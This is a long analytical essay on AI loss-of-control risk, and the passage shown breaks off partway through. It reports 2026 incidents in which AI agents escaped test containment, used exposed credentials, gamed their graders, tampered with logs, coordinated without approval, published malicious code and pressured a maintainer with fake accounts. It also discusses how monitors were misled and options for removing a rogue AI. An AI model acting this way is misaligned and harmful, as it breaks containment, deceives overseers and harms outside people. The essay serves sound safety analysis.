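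The largest incident involved the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's servers in July while looking for the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet, but it found that they got out through an unknown flaw in a shared software service, collected login details that people had left exposed online, and used those details to enter parts of Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had coordinated in ways nobody had approved. The agents worked for days on tricking the program that scored them and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI found little evidence that they also tried to deceive human reviewers.

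Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

OpenAI was slow to realize what was happening. On 27 June an alert led its staff to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. It could have switched the agents off at any time in those eleven days, but did not know that it needed to.

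Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which testers had told a Claude model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way it had wanted an email account, which required a phone number, so it had searched for cryptocurrency that could buy one. The task was to find a hidden string of characters and had nothing to do with money, so this is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

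In one of the other three cases, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. In another, an internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it realized that it wasn't. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran the situation. In the third, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon its task and finding no way to do so.

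Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic also acknowledged that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

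AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so configuration mistakes can't explain its case. AISI's *Incident Report* states that it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and the other models in one of their 79. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI (2026) reported that nobody was harmed.

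None of these incidents was a full loss of control. OpenAI and AISI contained the activity once they understood it, and Anthropic's runs had already ended when it discovered what the models had done. The incidents are good evidence that capable models sometimes act against their operators' wishes, but they provide much less evidence about whether people could stop a model running on someone else's hardware.

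As the goal argument predicts, models gained access and login details as means to an end, and one looked for money. But at least one Claude model tried to stop working and could not, which does not support the argument's prediction that AI systems will resist shutdown.

### The replay experiment

Mythos 5 might have mistaken the people it attacked in the AISI test for characters in the exercise, since it referred to them as "personas". If that mistake explained its behaviour, learning that they were real should have stopped it.

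Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, a model's software periodically condenses the work so far into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers made one for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed one.

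After about four additions, the model's answers were more often right than wrong, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 per cent. A plain prohibition worked much better than evidence of harm, but not well enough to rely on.

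Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Claude models, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Mythos 5 also gave more bad reasons than any other model for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. If the errors had been random, some would presumably have supported the opposite conclusion.

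A weakness of the experiment is that models were correct to treat the replay as a simulation. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognized the simulation too often. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, partly because some models also describe real situations as simulated. That seems right, since Mythos 5 had already described its situation as simulated while on the real internet.

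### Misaligned, or doing what training rewarded?

Vishal Misra, the Columbia computer scientist who blamed lax test environments, was skeptical of talk of rogue AI. He told the Associated Press in September that agents had communicated "because they were rewarded for communicating with each other", and that no security engineer would have let such a system run.

OpenAI's findings largely support Misra's account of the training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. Agents also made more attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems, and the more serious kinds of unapproved communication between them increased. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an approved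 tool, and thinks this habit carried over to improvised channels.

OpenAI nevertheless calls the behaviour misaligned. An AI is misaligned if it doesn't act as its developers intend. If its training rewards something they didn't intend, it can do exactly what was rewarded and still be misaligned. OpenAI wanted to know whether its agents could write exploits, while the agents worked towards a passing score, so their aims differed even if the agents had no larger plan.

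The disagreement matters more for what people should expect next. If Misra's reading is right, better rewards and stronger containment should prevent most incidents of this kind, and there is no reason to imagine an AI with an agenda. But companies would also have produced the behaviour through ordinary efforts to make their models persistent and useful, and any company that trains models in a similar way could do the same by accident. Misra's reading therefore does not make the loss-of-control premise much less likely.

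Anthropic interprets the problem as a disposition that a model may carry into other settings. If so, containment would protect people only where someone had built it properly. The replay experiment slightly favours this interpretation, because Mythos 5 kept attacking when it had enough information to conclude that it should not. But Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that come with its public products. Neither point offers much reassurance about stolen or open-weight models, because whoever runs them can leave those protections out.

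Recklessness alone could be enough for the weak version of the argument. An agent with an endless task, such as making money or keeping a service online, might keep running without ever forming an aim of its own if its hardware were beyond its operators' reach. The agents in the 2026 incidents did not persist in this way. The runs in Anthropic's incidents, for example, each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

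### When nobody can check

Checking what AI has done is already too much work for people alone. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person reading one record a minute would have needed about 77 working years to get through those 9.2 million, and many were far too long to read in a minute.

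Using AI to check AI works only if the checker isn't misled. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, and the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Checks on a model's actions seem harder to mislead than checks on its reasons for them.

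Testing a model before release has a similar problem. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, its results are weak evidence of how it will behave when it doesn't. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The still newer Opus 5.5 did not attack at all in AISI's replays, but it also showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment, which AISI thinks may partly explain the improvement.

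Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues more broadly in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that superhuman general AI would be inherently uncontrollable, because people can't control something they can neither understand nor predict. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and that people could still control powerful AI tools that lacked this combination.

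Aguirre's argument is too strong as a general principle. Zookeepers can't predict what a tiger will do next, but they can build a wall it can't climb because they know roughly how high tigers jump. Nobody would have comparable knowledge of an AI more capable than the people containing it, and OpenAI's agents have already escaped through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust any single barrier, but it doesn't show that every combination of barriers would fail.

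### The claim that control is mathematically impossible

Some researchers have tried to support this worry with a mathematical proof that starts from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

The computer scientist Fred Cohen used a similar argument in *Computer Viruses* (1984) to show that no program can detect every virus. By a virus, Cohen meant a program that copies itself into other programs. The proof works by contradiction:

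1. Suppose a detector can correctly classify every program as a virus or not a virus.
2. Somebody could then write a program that runs the detector on itself.
3. If the detector's answer is "virus", the program does nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects other programs.
4. The detector is wrong in both cases, so no such detector can exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the halting problem to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Their proof assumes a checker that can always determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any harmless program T, someone could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program harms people only if T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T, so the checker can't exist.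 Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, since it could in principle run any program.

The proof is sound, but "in general" here means that no single procedure can always finish and correctly determine whether a program is harmful, for every possible program. A correct answer is still possible for particular programs. For example, a program that prints "hello" once and then stops will clearly stop. A checker can also return "can't tell", and its owner can refuse to run any program that gets that result. Such a checker would reject some harmless programs, but it would never have to approve a harmful one.

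The proof also does not depend on the AI being superintelligent. The same result holds for the programs that people write every day, and companies run those without losing control of them. An AI that can write any program is dangerous in this respect only if somebody lets it run whatever it writes.

The proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with n bits of memory and no outside input can be in only 2ⁿ different states. If it hasn't stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop, so in principle the halting problem can be solved for real machines. This doesn't help in practice, because even 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the obstacle is then the amount of computation needed for checking, which engineers can often reduce by designing programs that are easier to check.

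The halting problem is mostly irrelevant to AI models. A model like Claude produces each piece of text in a fixed number of arithmetic steps, so each calculation is certain to finish. The hard part is defining harm. The machine-checked proofs that Claude wrote for software libraries cover properties that people can state exactly, such as the absence of a memory error. "Does not harm people" can't be stated that exactly, because the same bank transfer can pay a bill or rob a pensioner, depending on facts that aren't in the program.

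Engineers may therefore have more success with proofs about the system that confines an AI than with proofs about the AI itself. The statement "No data leaves this machine except through this channel" is precise enough to prove, at least for a small and carefully written system. OpenAI's agents escaped through a software flaw of the kind that such a proof could rule out. The proof would not have helped in the other incidents, because a configuration mistake had connected Anthropic's models to the internet and AISI had connected its models on purpose.

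## Whether the damage could be undone

The literature on the cyber singularity asserts that it would be irreversible but offers hardly any argument for this. "Irreversible" could mean that people can't remove the AI from the networks, that they can't repair the harm even after removing it, or that they have a working off switch but can't use it because society depends on the same machines as the AI.

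Stopping the AI might not undo the damage. An AI that ran for one afternoon could publish a country's medical records, and deleting the AI would not make them private again.

Removal is almost never impossible in the strict sense, since people could in principle wipe every computer on Earth. A more practical test is whether removal would cost less than living with the AI. Let R be the cost of trying to remove it, p the chance that the attempt works, and H the harm that success would prevent. The attempt is worth making if

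R < pH

Suppose an AI would steal $2 billion a year for the next ten years, so H is $20 billion. A clean-up with a 50% chance of success would be worth up to $10 billion. An internet shutdown that cost $50 billion would not be worth it even if it were certain to work.

By this test, an AI that did very little harm might stay in the networks permanently because nobody thought it worth removing. The weak version of the argument would then be true but not very alarming. It would be alarming if the AI did great harm and removing it would cost even more than that harm. The test also wrongly treats society as a single decision-maker. The owner of an infected laptop pays to clean it, while strangers suffer the attacks it launches, so an infection can persist even when removing it would benefit society as a whole.

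### Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, shortly after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw it used. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then the worm's makers had also added the ability to spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords.

Infected machines tried to contact 250 new internet addresses every day to collect instructions. Defenders had to block all of these addresses, because the attackers needed to register only one. A group of companies, academics and internet registries mostly managed this, though two slips in March 2009 let the attackers upgrade part of the botnet. The attackers used it to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people, then largely abandoned it.

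Defenders had won the contest for control within months, but six years later nearly a million machines were still infected. The worm had disabled Windows updates and antivirus programs, so the usual automatic clean-up could not reach the infected machines. Some internet providers may also have considered the abandoned botnet too minor a threat to contact their customers about. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their machines, but Asghari and colleagues found that these had no visible effect. Clean-up even seemed to go more slowly than people were replacing Windows XP computers.

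Dark Reading's *Conficker* puts the number of machines infected by the worm in 2008 at 9 million. If that fell to 1 million in six years, it halved about every two years, and at the same pace the last infected machine would disappear almost forty years after that. This estimate is rough because the two counts may not be comparable. Infected machines change internet addresses, which can inflate a count tenfold. Even so, more than nine years after the worm appeared, one security company's software was still blocking it about 330,000 times a year.

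Conficker is mixed evidence about AI. Defenders beat it by cutting the connection between the infected machines and the people directing them. That could work against a botnet directed by an AI in a data centre, but not against copies of an AI that can each plan for themselves. On the other hand, Conficker used almost none of its hosts' computing power, while a capable AI model needs so much that the hardware's owner would probably notice. Conficker also survived partly because it had stopped doing much, so people had little reason to remove it.

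### The CrowdStrike outage

The faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 affected about as many machines as Conficker, but the outcome was very different. The Hacker News (2024) traced the fault to a mismatch between the update, which called for 21 inputs, and the program on customers' machines, which supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checks before release had missed the mistake.

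The update was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Many of the 8.5 million affected computers restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again, so they could not download the correction and people had to repair them by hand. Still, CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

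Owners will pay to fix a computer that won't start, but they have less reason to remove Conficker because an infected computer mostly still works. An AI that did obvious damage would also give owners a strong reason to act. But CrowdStrike could tell everyone exactly which file to delete, and the file did not reinstall itself. Ten days is therefore an optimistic estimate for removing an AI that resists. It also covers only the computer repairs, which did not bring back cancelled flights or missed hospital appointments.

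TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that the update hit less than 1 per cent of Windows devices. It caused so much disruption because many airlines, hospitals and other large organizations relied on the same supplier. But this dependence also helped the recovery, because a single company could diagnose the fault and issue a fix for everyone.

### The outages of November 2026

Two years later, a series of failures in one week led many people to suspect an attack. The table follows *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

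| Date | Organization | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services worldwide | In part, a hidden defect in a network fix begun over the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | All US departures, for more than four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departing flights | A system outage |
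| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins to its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A network for classified information | Routine maintenance |

The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that an attacker had caused them, and Microsoft said AI agents had not caused its outage. Someone breached an unclassified CIA system, but there is no sign that the breach was related to the outages.

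AI may still have contributed indirectly. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, blames several of the failures on companies rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. The best evidence is a statement by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that some NSA systems did not come back up after staff patched them in response to PHP2Shell. But Microsoft had begun deploying its defective fix months before PHP2Shell became public, so that emergency can't explain the largest corporate outage.

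The indirect link is likely to become more important as the number of patches grows. Goldstein (2026) reports in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November alone. If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, the chance of at least one outage would be about 10 per cent. Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, used to wait for other organizations to discover whether a patch broke anything, but thinks companies can no longer do so.

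The affected services came back fairly quickly, which suggests that this kind of damage can be repaired, but the outages also showed how heavily people depend on those services. A four-hour halt to departures disrupted air travel well after it ended, and Mathis (2026) reported in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the cluster of outages set off panic buying. A deliberate shutdown to remove an AI would have to affect many such services at once, probably for much longer.

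### RAND's options for removing a rogue AI

Officials would first have to work out what they were dealing with. *Infinite Potential*, from the US research institute RAND, describes an exercise in which participants advised the president during a global cyberattack. They didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second round, set about a week later. An AI that could copy itself in hours would have had plenty of time to spread by then.

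The most detailed study of what governments could then do is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, also of RAND. It covers measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global reach. The hypothetical AI has spread around the world, threatens humanity and can survive without people to maintain its hardware.

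| Option | Main cost | Why it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Loss of power and communications across whole regions, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings shield computers, and the AI might restore itself from backups |
| Have the companies that run the internet's backbone stop directing traffic | Loss of most internet services | Most of these companies are probably outside the US, and the AI might find other routes |
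| Shut down the central servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | Loss of most services that people reach by name | Stored copies would keep working for about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses |
| Disconnect undersea cables and the sites where networks meet | Loss of fast international connections | There are over 1,000 such sites and about 600 cables, besides private links and satellites |
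| Release "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves and use up computing power | Loss of computing power that people need | The AI might wipe them out |
| Release a "hunter/killer AI" to find and delete the rogue AI | A risk of losing control of a second AI | Limits that keep it under control might make it too weak |

The nuclear option is the least attractive. One explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The power grid would probably suffer more than the computers, and people would need the grid to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack. In the cost test,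 R would be enormous and p low, so the option makes sense only if human survival is at stake, and perhaps it doesn't make sense even then.

Shutting down the internet would contain the AI, but people would still have to remove it from each machine without being able to send instructions or patches online. The clean-up of the Conficker worm was incomplete after six years, even with a working internet. Unless people cleaned the machines much faster this time, the AI could start spreading again as soon as the machines were back online.

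A partial shutdown might still be useful, because slow connections especially hinder the copying of large AI models. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange sites and some important groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. At a hundredth of the speed of a home connection, a trillion-parameter model would take about three months to copy instead of 22 hours, while people could still send text messages. The smallest models would still take only about nine hours to copy.

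Vermeer considers the AI tools more likely to work, though still speculative. A hunter/killer AI could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever hardware it could get. The Welchia worm of 2003, which somebody apparently released to do good, is a discouraging precedent. It deleted a worse worm called Blaster and installed the patch that kept Blaster out, but it created so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy's.

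These results show that the US has no reliable way to stop such an AI worldwide, but they don't rule out removing it. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or separating part of a network, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better whenever officials know where the AI is running. The study also assumes an extremely capable opponent. An AI that only met the weak version's requirements might not be able to rebuild the internet's routes or manage without human maintenance. Vermeer advises agreeing on responses with other countries in advance and, above all, preventing such a crisis.

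### Electricity, chips and backups

The damage might be reversible because AI runs on physical machines. Even in Aguirre's scenario of an AI on a cloud company's hardware, the company can unplug the AI as soon as it finds out. Thickstun described a harder case to the Associated Press, in which people shut down copies in one country while others appear in Russia, beyond their reach. Cutting the power therefore works only if the people who control each site cooperate.

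Hardware also wears out, and an AI could not make or install new chips without robots or human helpers. This limit offers little protection on neglected machines, which can run for many years, as Conficker showed. It offers more protection against the most capable models, because they run on expensive computers that owners are unlikely to forget about.

Backups make it possible to wipe a machine and start again. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) describes how the shipping company Maersk recovered from the 2017 NotPetya outbreak. Maersk had copies of most of its data, but the malware had wiped all but one of the roughly 150 servers that controlled access to its network. The servers were meant to back each other up, so nobody had planned for losing them all at once. The remaining server was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Using its data,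 staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days.

Maersk's surviving copy was offline by luck, but other organizations can keep one disconnected on purpose. An intruder that waits is harder to recover from. If a company keeps daily backups for 30 days and an AI has been in its systems for 31, every backup may contain the AI. The company can reinstall its programs from clean originals and restore only its data, but that won't fix any data the AI has been quietly altering. A bank whose records have been slightly wrong for a year might never establish who owned what. Backups protect well against destruction but much less well against slow corruption, and they can't undo the theft of secrets.

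### How far isolation protects

Some critical systems have no connection to the internet. The most famous attack on one of them used Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm could spread on USB sticks, so it could get in when somebody carried one inside. It then changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Albright, Brannan and Walrond estimated in 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

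Stuxnet also spread beyond its intended target. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) counted about 100,000 infected computers, many outside Iran. Its makers had at least programmed it to stop spreading in June 2012.

Isolation is therefore not a guarantee, and many systems are less isolated than their owners believe. In 2011 Sean McGurk, a US cybersecurity official, told Congress that hundreds of inspections had found no industrial control network that was separate from the company's office network. On average, the inspections found 11 direct connections between the two. That figure is old, but the reasons for such connections remain. Even a fully isolated system needs someone to bring in updates.

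But Stuxnet is better evidence that an attacker can damage an isolated system than that an AI could keep running in one. The worm's makers had to study the plant beforehand and build their plan into a small program. An AI agent's main advantage is that it can observe a system and adapt, which requires either a connection to the outside or hardware inside that can run the model. The small controllers that operate pumps and centrifuges can't run it. Iran also replaced the broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium, so even this damage was reversible.

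### Working without computers

Where people can do the work by hand, they can manage with the computers switched off. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand for about 225,000 customers. Maersk's chairman said the company handled about 80 per cent of its usual volume, largely by hand, during the ten days it spent rebuilding its computer systems.

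Manual work is much less practical for services that handle huge numbers of small transactions. If a clerk could process one payment a minute for eight hours, a bank with 10 million payments a day would need about 21,000 clerks. It would also need paper records of every account from before the shutdown. Hospitals are somewhere in between, because nurses can write notes on paper for a few days but modern scanners can't be operated manually.

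These fallbacks also disappear unless somebody pays to keep them. A power company that automates its substations may stop employing the crews who could run them by hand. Removing an AI would then cause more disruption than before, even if the AI had not improved. Society could become too dependent on its networks to switch them off, without anyone having decided to let that happen. Practising the fallbacks helps, but it carries risks. According to Goldstein, one of the November outages began with a disaster recovery test.

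## How rivalry between states bears on the risk

No government can switch off a data centre in another country, so removing an AI from the world's networks would require states to cooperate. Ebrahim fears that they will compete instead, and that this competition could lead to a cyber singularity.

### The arms race as a trap

Ebrahim argues that AI's speed, scale, automation and anonymity encourage an arms race. Each state seeks a small advantage over its rivals, and as a result they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

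Ebrahim says little about how each feature intensifies the race, but the links are fairly clear. A fast attack can succeed before the rival responds. An attack that works on one machine will often work on thousands of others with little extra effort. An automated attack doesn't need thousands of trained operators, and anonymity makes it hard for the victim to retaliate.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this becomes a trap. Suppose two states each choose every year whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. A state that races alone gains 5 points from its lead, and its rival loses 5. If both make the same choice, neither gains a lead. Each state that races also adds a 1 per cent chance that somebody loses control of an AI, in which case both states lose 200 points. Each state therefore loses an expected 2 points for every state that races.

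| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: 3 |
| **A races** | A: 3, B: −7 | A: −4, B: −4 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (3 rather than 0) or races (−4 rather than −7). B faces the same choice, so both race and get −4, although each would have got 0 if both had held back.

Three changes could dissolve the trap:

- **Shared fear of losing control.** Racing pays only while a lead is worth more to a state than the harm its own racing is likely to do it. With these numbers, it stops paying once a state thinks its racing adds more than a 2.5 per cent chance of disaster. Both states have to believe this, because if only one does, it holds back and falls behind.
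- **Verification.** If each state can see what the other is doing and respond before a lead develops, neither can expect to race alone. The realistic outcomes are then 0 for both or −4 for both, and holding back is better.
- **Repeated play.** Suppose each state holds back until it catches the other racing, and then races for good. A cheat gains 3 points for a year and loses 4 in every later year. Cheating doesn't pay if a state gives each year at least 43 per cent of the weight it gives the year before. If cheating stays hidden for three years, the figure rises to 75 per cent.

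Anonymity therefore damages cooperation by encouraging attacks and delaying punishment. But Ebrahim also notes that AI can help identify attackers, because it can analyse far more clues than people can, so AI's net effect on anonymity is unclear.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can develop AI faster by neglecting safety, and finds that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Inspections can reassure a state that its rival is holding back, but if they show that the rival is a month behind, they may encourage both sides to cut corners on safety.

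Ebrahim's chapter calls AGI the next "offset strategy", meaning a technological lead that deters rivals, as nuclear weapons and stealth technology did. But by Ebrahim's definition, nobody controls a cyber singularity, so it would give no state an advantage. States would race towards one only if they expected to stop in time or didn't believe in the danger.

### A global corps of AI talent

Ebrahim's remedy is a global service corps of AI specialists. A commission would recruit, train and retain them, perhaps as a reserve force, and countries would share what they learned. Ebrahim hopes this would counter a "brain drain" to private companies, make the race less unequal and give groups other than governments a say.

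The brain drain is plausible, though the two works Ebrahim cites for it date from 2009 and 2011. Companies built the leading models of 2026 and presumably employ many of the people who know how to build such models, so a corps would have to compete with those companies for staff. It would also need a large supply of chips, without which its experts couldn't train a frontier model or do much research on one.

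States have very unequal access to chips. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was defending his government's policy, said that the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200 and that China's own chips were "probably many years behind". But a gap in chips doesn't produce an equal gap in models. AISI found that the best open-weight models, some of them Chinese, were only months behind on cyber tasks. Still, moving specialists between countries would do little to even out access to chips.

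A corps that built AI might also make the race worse. The proposal wouldn't reduce the value of a lead, and helping weaker competitors catch up could leave everyone with less time for safety. A corps of inspectors seems more promising, because it could provide the verification that states need in order to cooperate. METR assessed Anthropic with only a small team, but it needed access, and a state would probably be more secretive about a military project than Anthropic was about its research.

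### Military AI cyber agents

States could also create an uncontrollable AI without racing to AGI. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations entirely on their own. At the time, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such a weapon. Dubber and Lazar argued that AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of an attack, and that the main thing missing was a reliable way to combine the stages and decide what to do once inside a network. Mythos Preview has since taken over small practice networks from start to finish, so that gap has narrowed.

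Dubber and Lazar think researchers have overlooked this danger. AI safety researchers have mostly worried about superintelligence, while specialists in military ethics have concentrated on physical "killer robots". Dubber and Lazar compare a rogue drone to an industrial accident because it soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, whereas software can copy itself and keep going.

A military agent might start copying itself because that helped it complete its mission, or its makers might give it that ability so that it could survive enemy defences. It could divide its model among machines in several countries and keep spare copies of each part. If defenders removed some machines, the rest could replace them. Defenders would have to find every fragment, and could never be sure they had found them all.

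Some doubts about the evidence on self-copying don't apply to this route. Critics of Anthropic's worm experiment objected that people had told the agents to spread, but a military developer could give the same instruction and train the model not to refuse. The AI wouldn't need a goal of its own to become uncontrollable, because it could keep following its orders after the people who gave them wanted it to stop.

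Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why states might build such a weapon anyway. Threatening another country's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful form of coercion. An agent could also act as a "cyber dead hand", which retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. That might appeal to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind could then lead states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

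The dead hand is the clearest case of a weapon designed to resist control. It has to keep working when its owner can't reach it, so cutting off communications won't stop it. Its makers could include a recall code, but an enemy who stole the code could disarm the weapon.

The case for building a dead hand has weaknesses. It deters only enemies who know about it, and revealing how it works would help them fix the flaws it exploits. An agent that could keep finding new flaws would partly avoid this problem. A state also risks harming itself, as NotPetya harmed Russian companies. The subversive trilemma suggests that fast, intense attacks are hard to control. A government that takes these risks seriously has a selfish reason not to build a weapon that copies itself, even without a treaty.

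Dubber and Lazar answer three objections, one of which is that such agents may be too brittle to work alone. They reply that software can interpret computer networks more easily than a battlefield, because data travels in standard formats. But a standard format doesn't show whether a server belongs to an army or a hospital, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it mistook for part of an exercise. An agent can be competent enough to spread and still choose the wrong target, so some kinds of brittleness make the weapon more dangerous.

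Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that a large model would be easy to spot by pointing out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being detected in time. They add that an agent could put its full model only on powerful, neglected machines. The comparison with theft is fair for copying a model, but running one also takes chips and electricity the whole time. Dubber and Lazar concede that an agent spread across distant machines would be slow and hard to coordinate. They expected the technology to be only a few years away, particularly for a well-funded state.

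They also doubt that a ban would work. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state that shows inspectors its exploits makes them worthless. Software also leaks, as it did when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* similarly predicts that UN efforts will have little effect while the main cyber powers resist meaningful limits. These are good reasons to expect cheating, but a ban could still discourage some states from building such weapons.

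Dubber and Lazar propose three kinds of countermeasure:

- **Counter-proliferation.** States should keep these tools from leaking and never give them to proxy groups. Researchers should weigh the risks before publishing powerful cyber models.
- **Defensive research.** Defenders need systems that detect unusual behaviour and early signs of copying, along with ways to mislead, trap or disable an agent.
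- **Resilient infrastructure.** Operators should separate critical networks from one another, keep manual controls, and store important records on paper or offline.

The last of these seems the safest investment, because it helps whether or not anyone detects the agent, and also after an ordinary outage. It would also make a shutdown less disruptive, which would make removing an AI more practical. Counter-proliferation looks harder than it did in 2025, since capable open-weight models are already available to anyone who wants to adapt one.

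### Is AGI a decisive weapon?

The more valuable states think a lead in AI would be, the more tempted they are to race for it. Ben Zweibelson and Jon Lindsay, who both write about AI and war, have almost opposite views on how valuable it would be.

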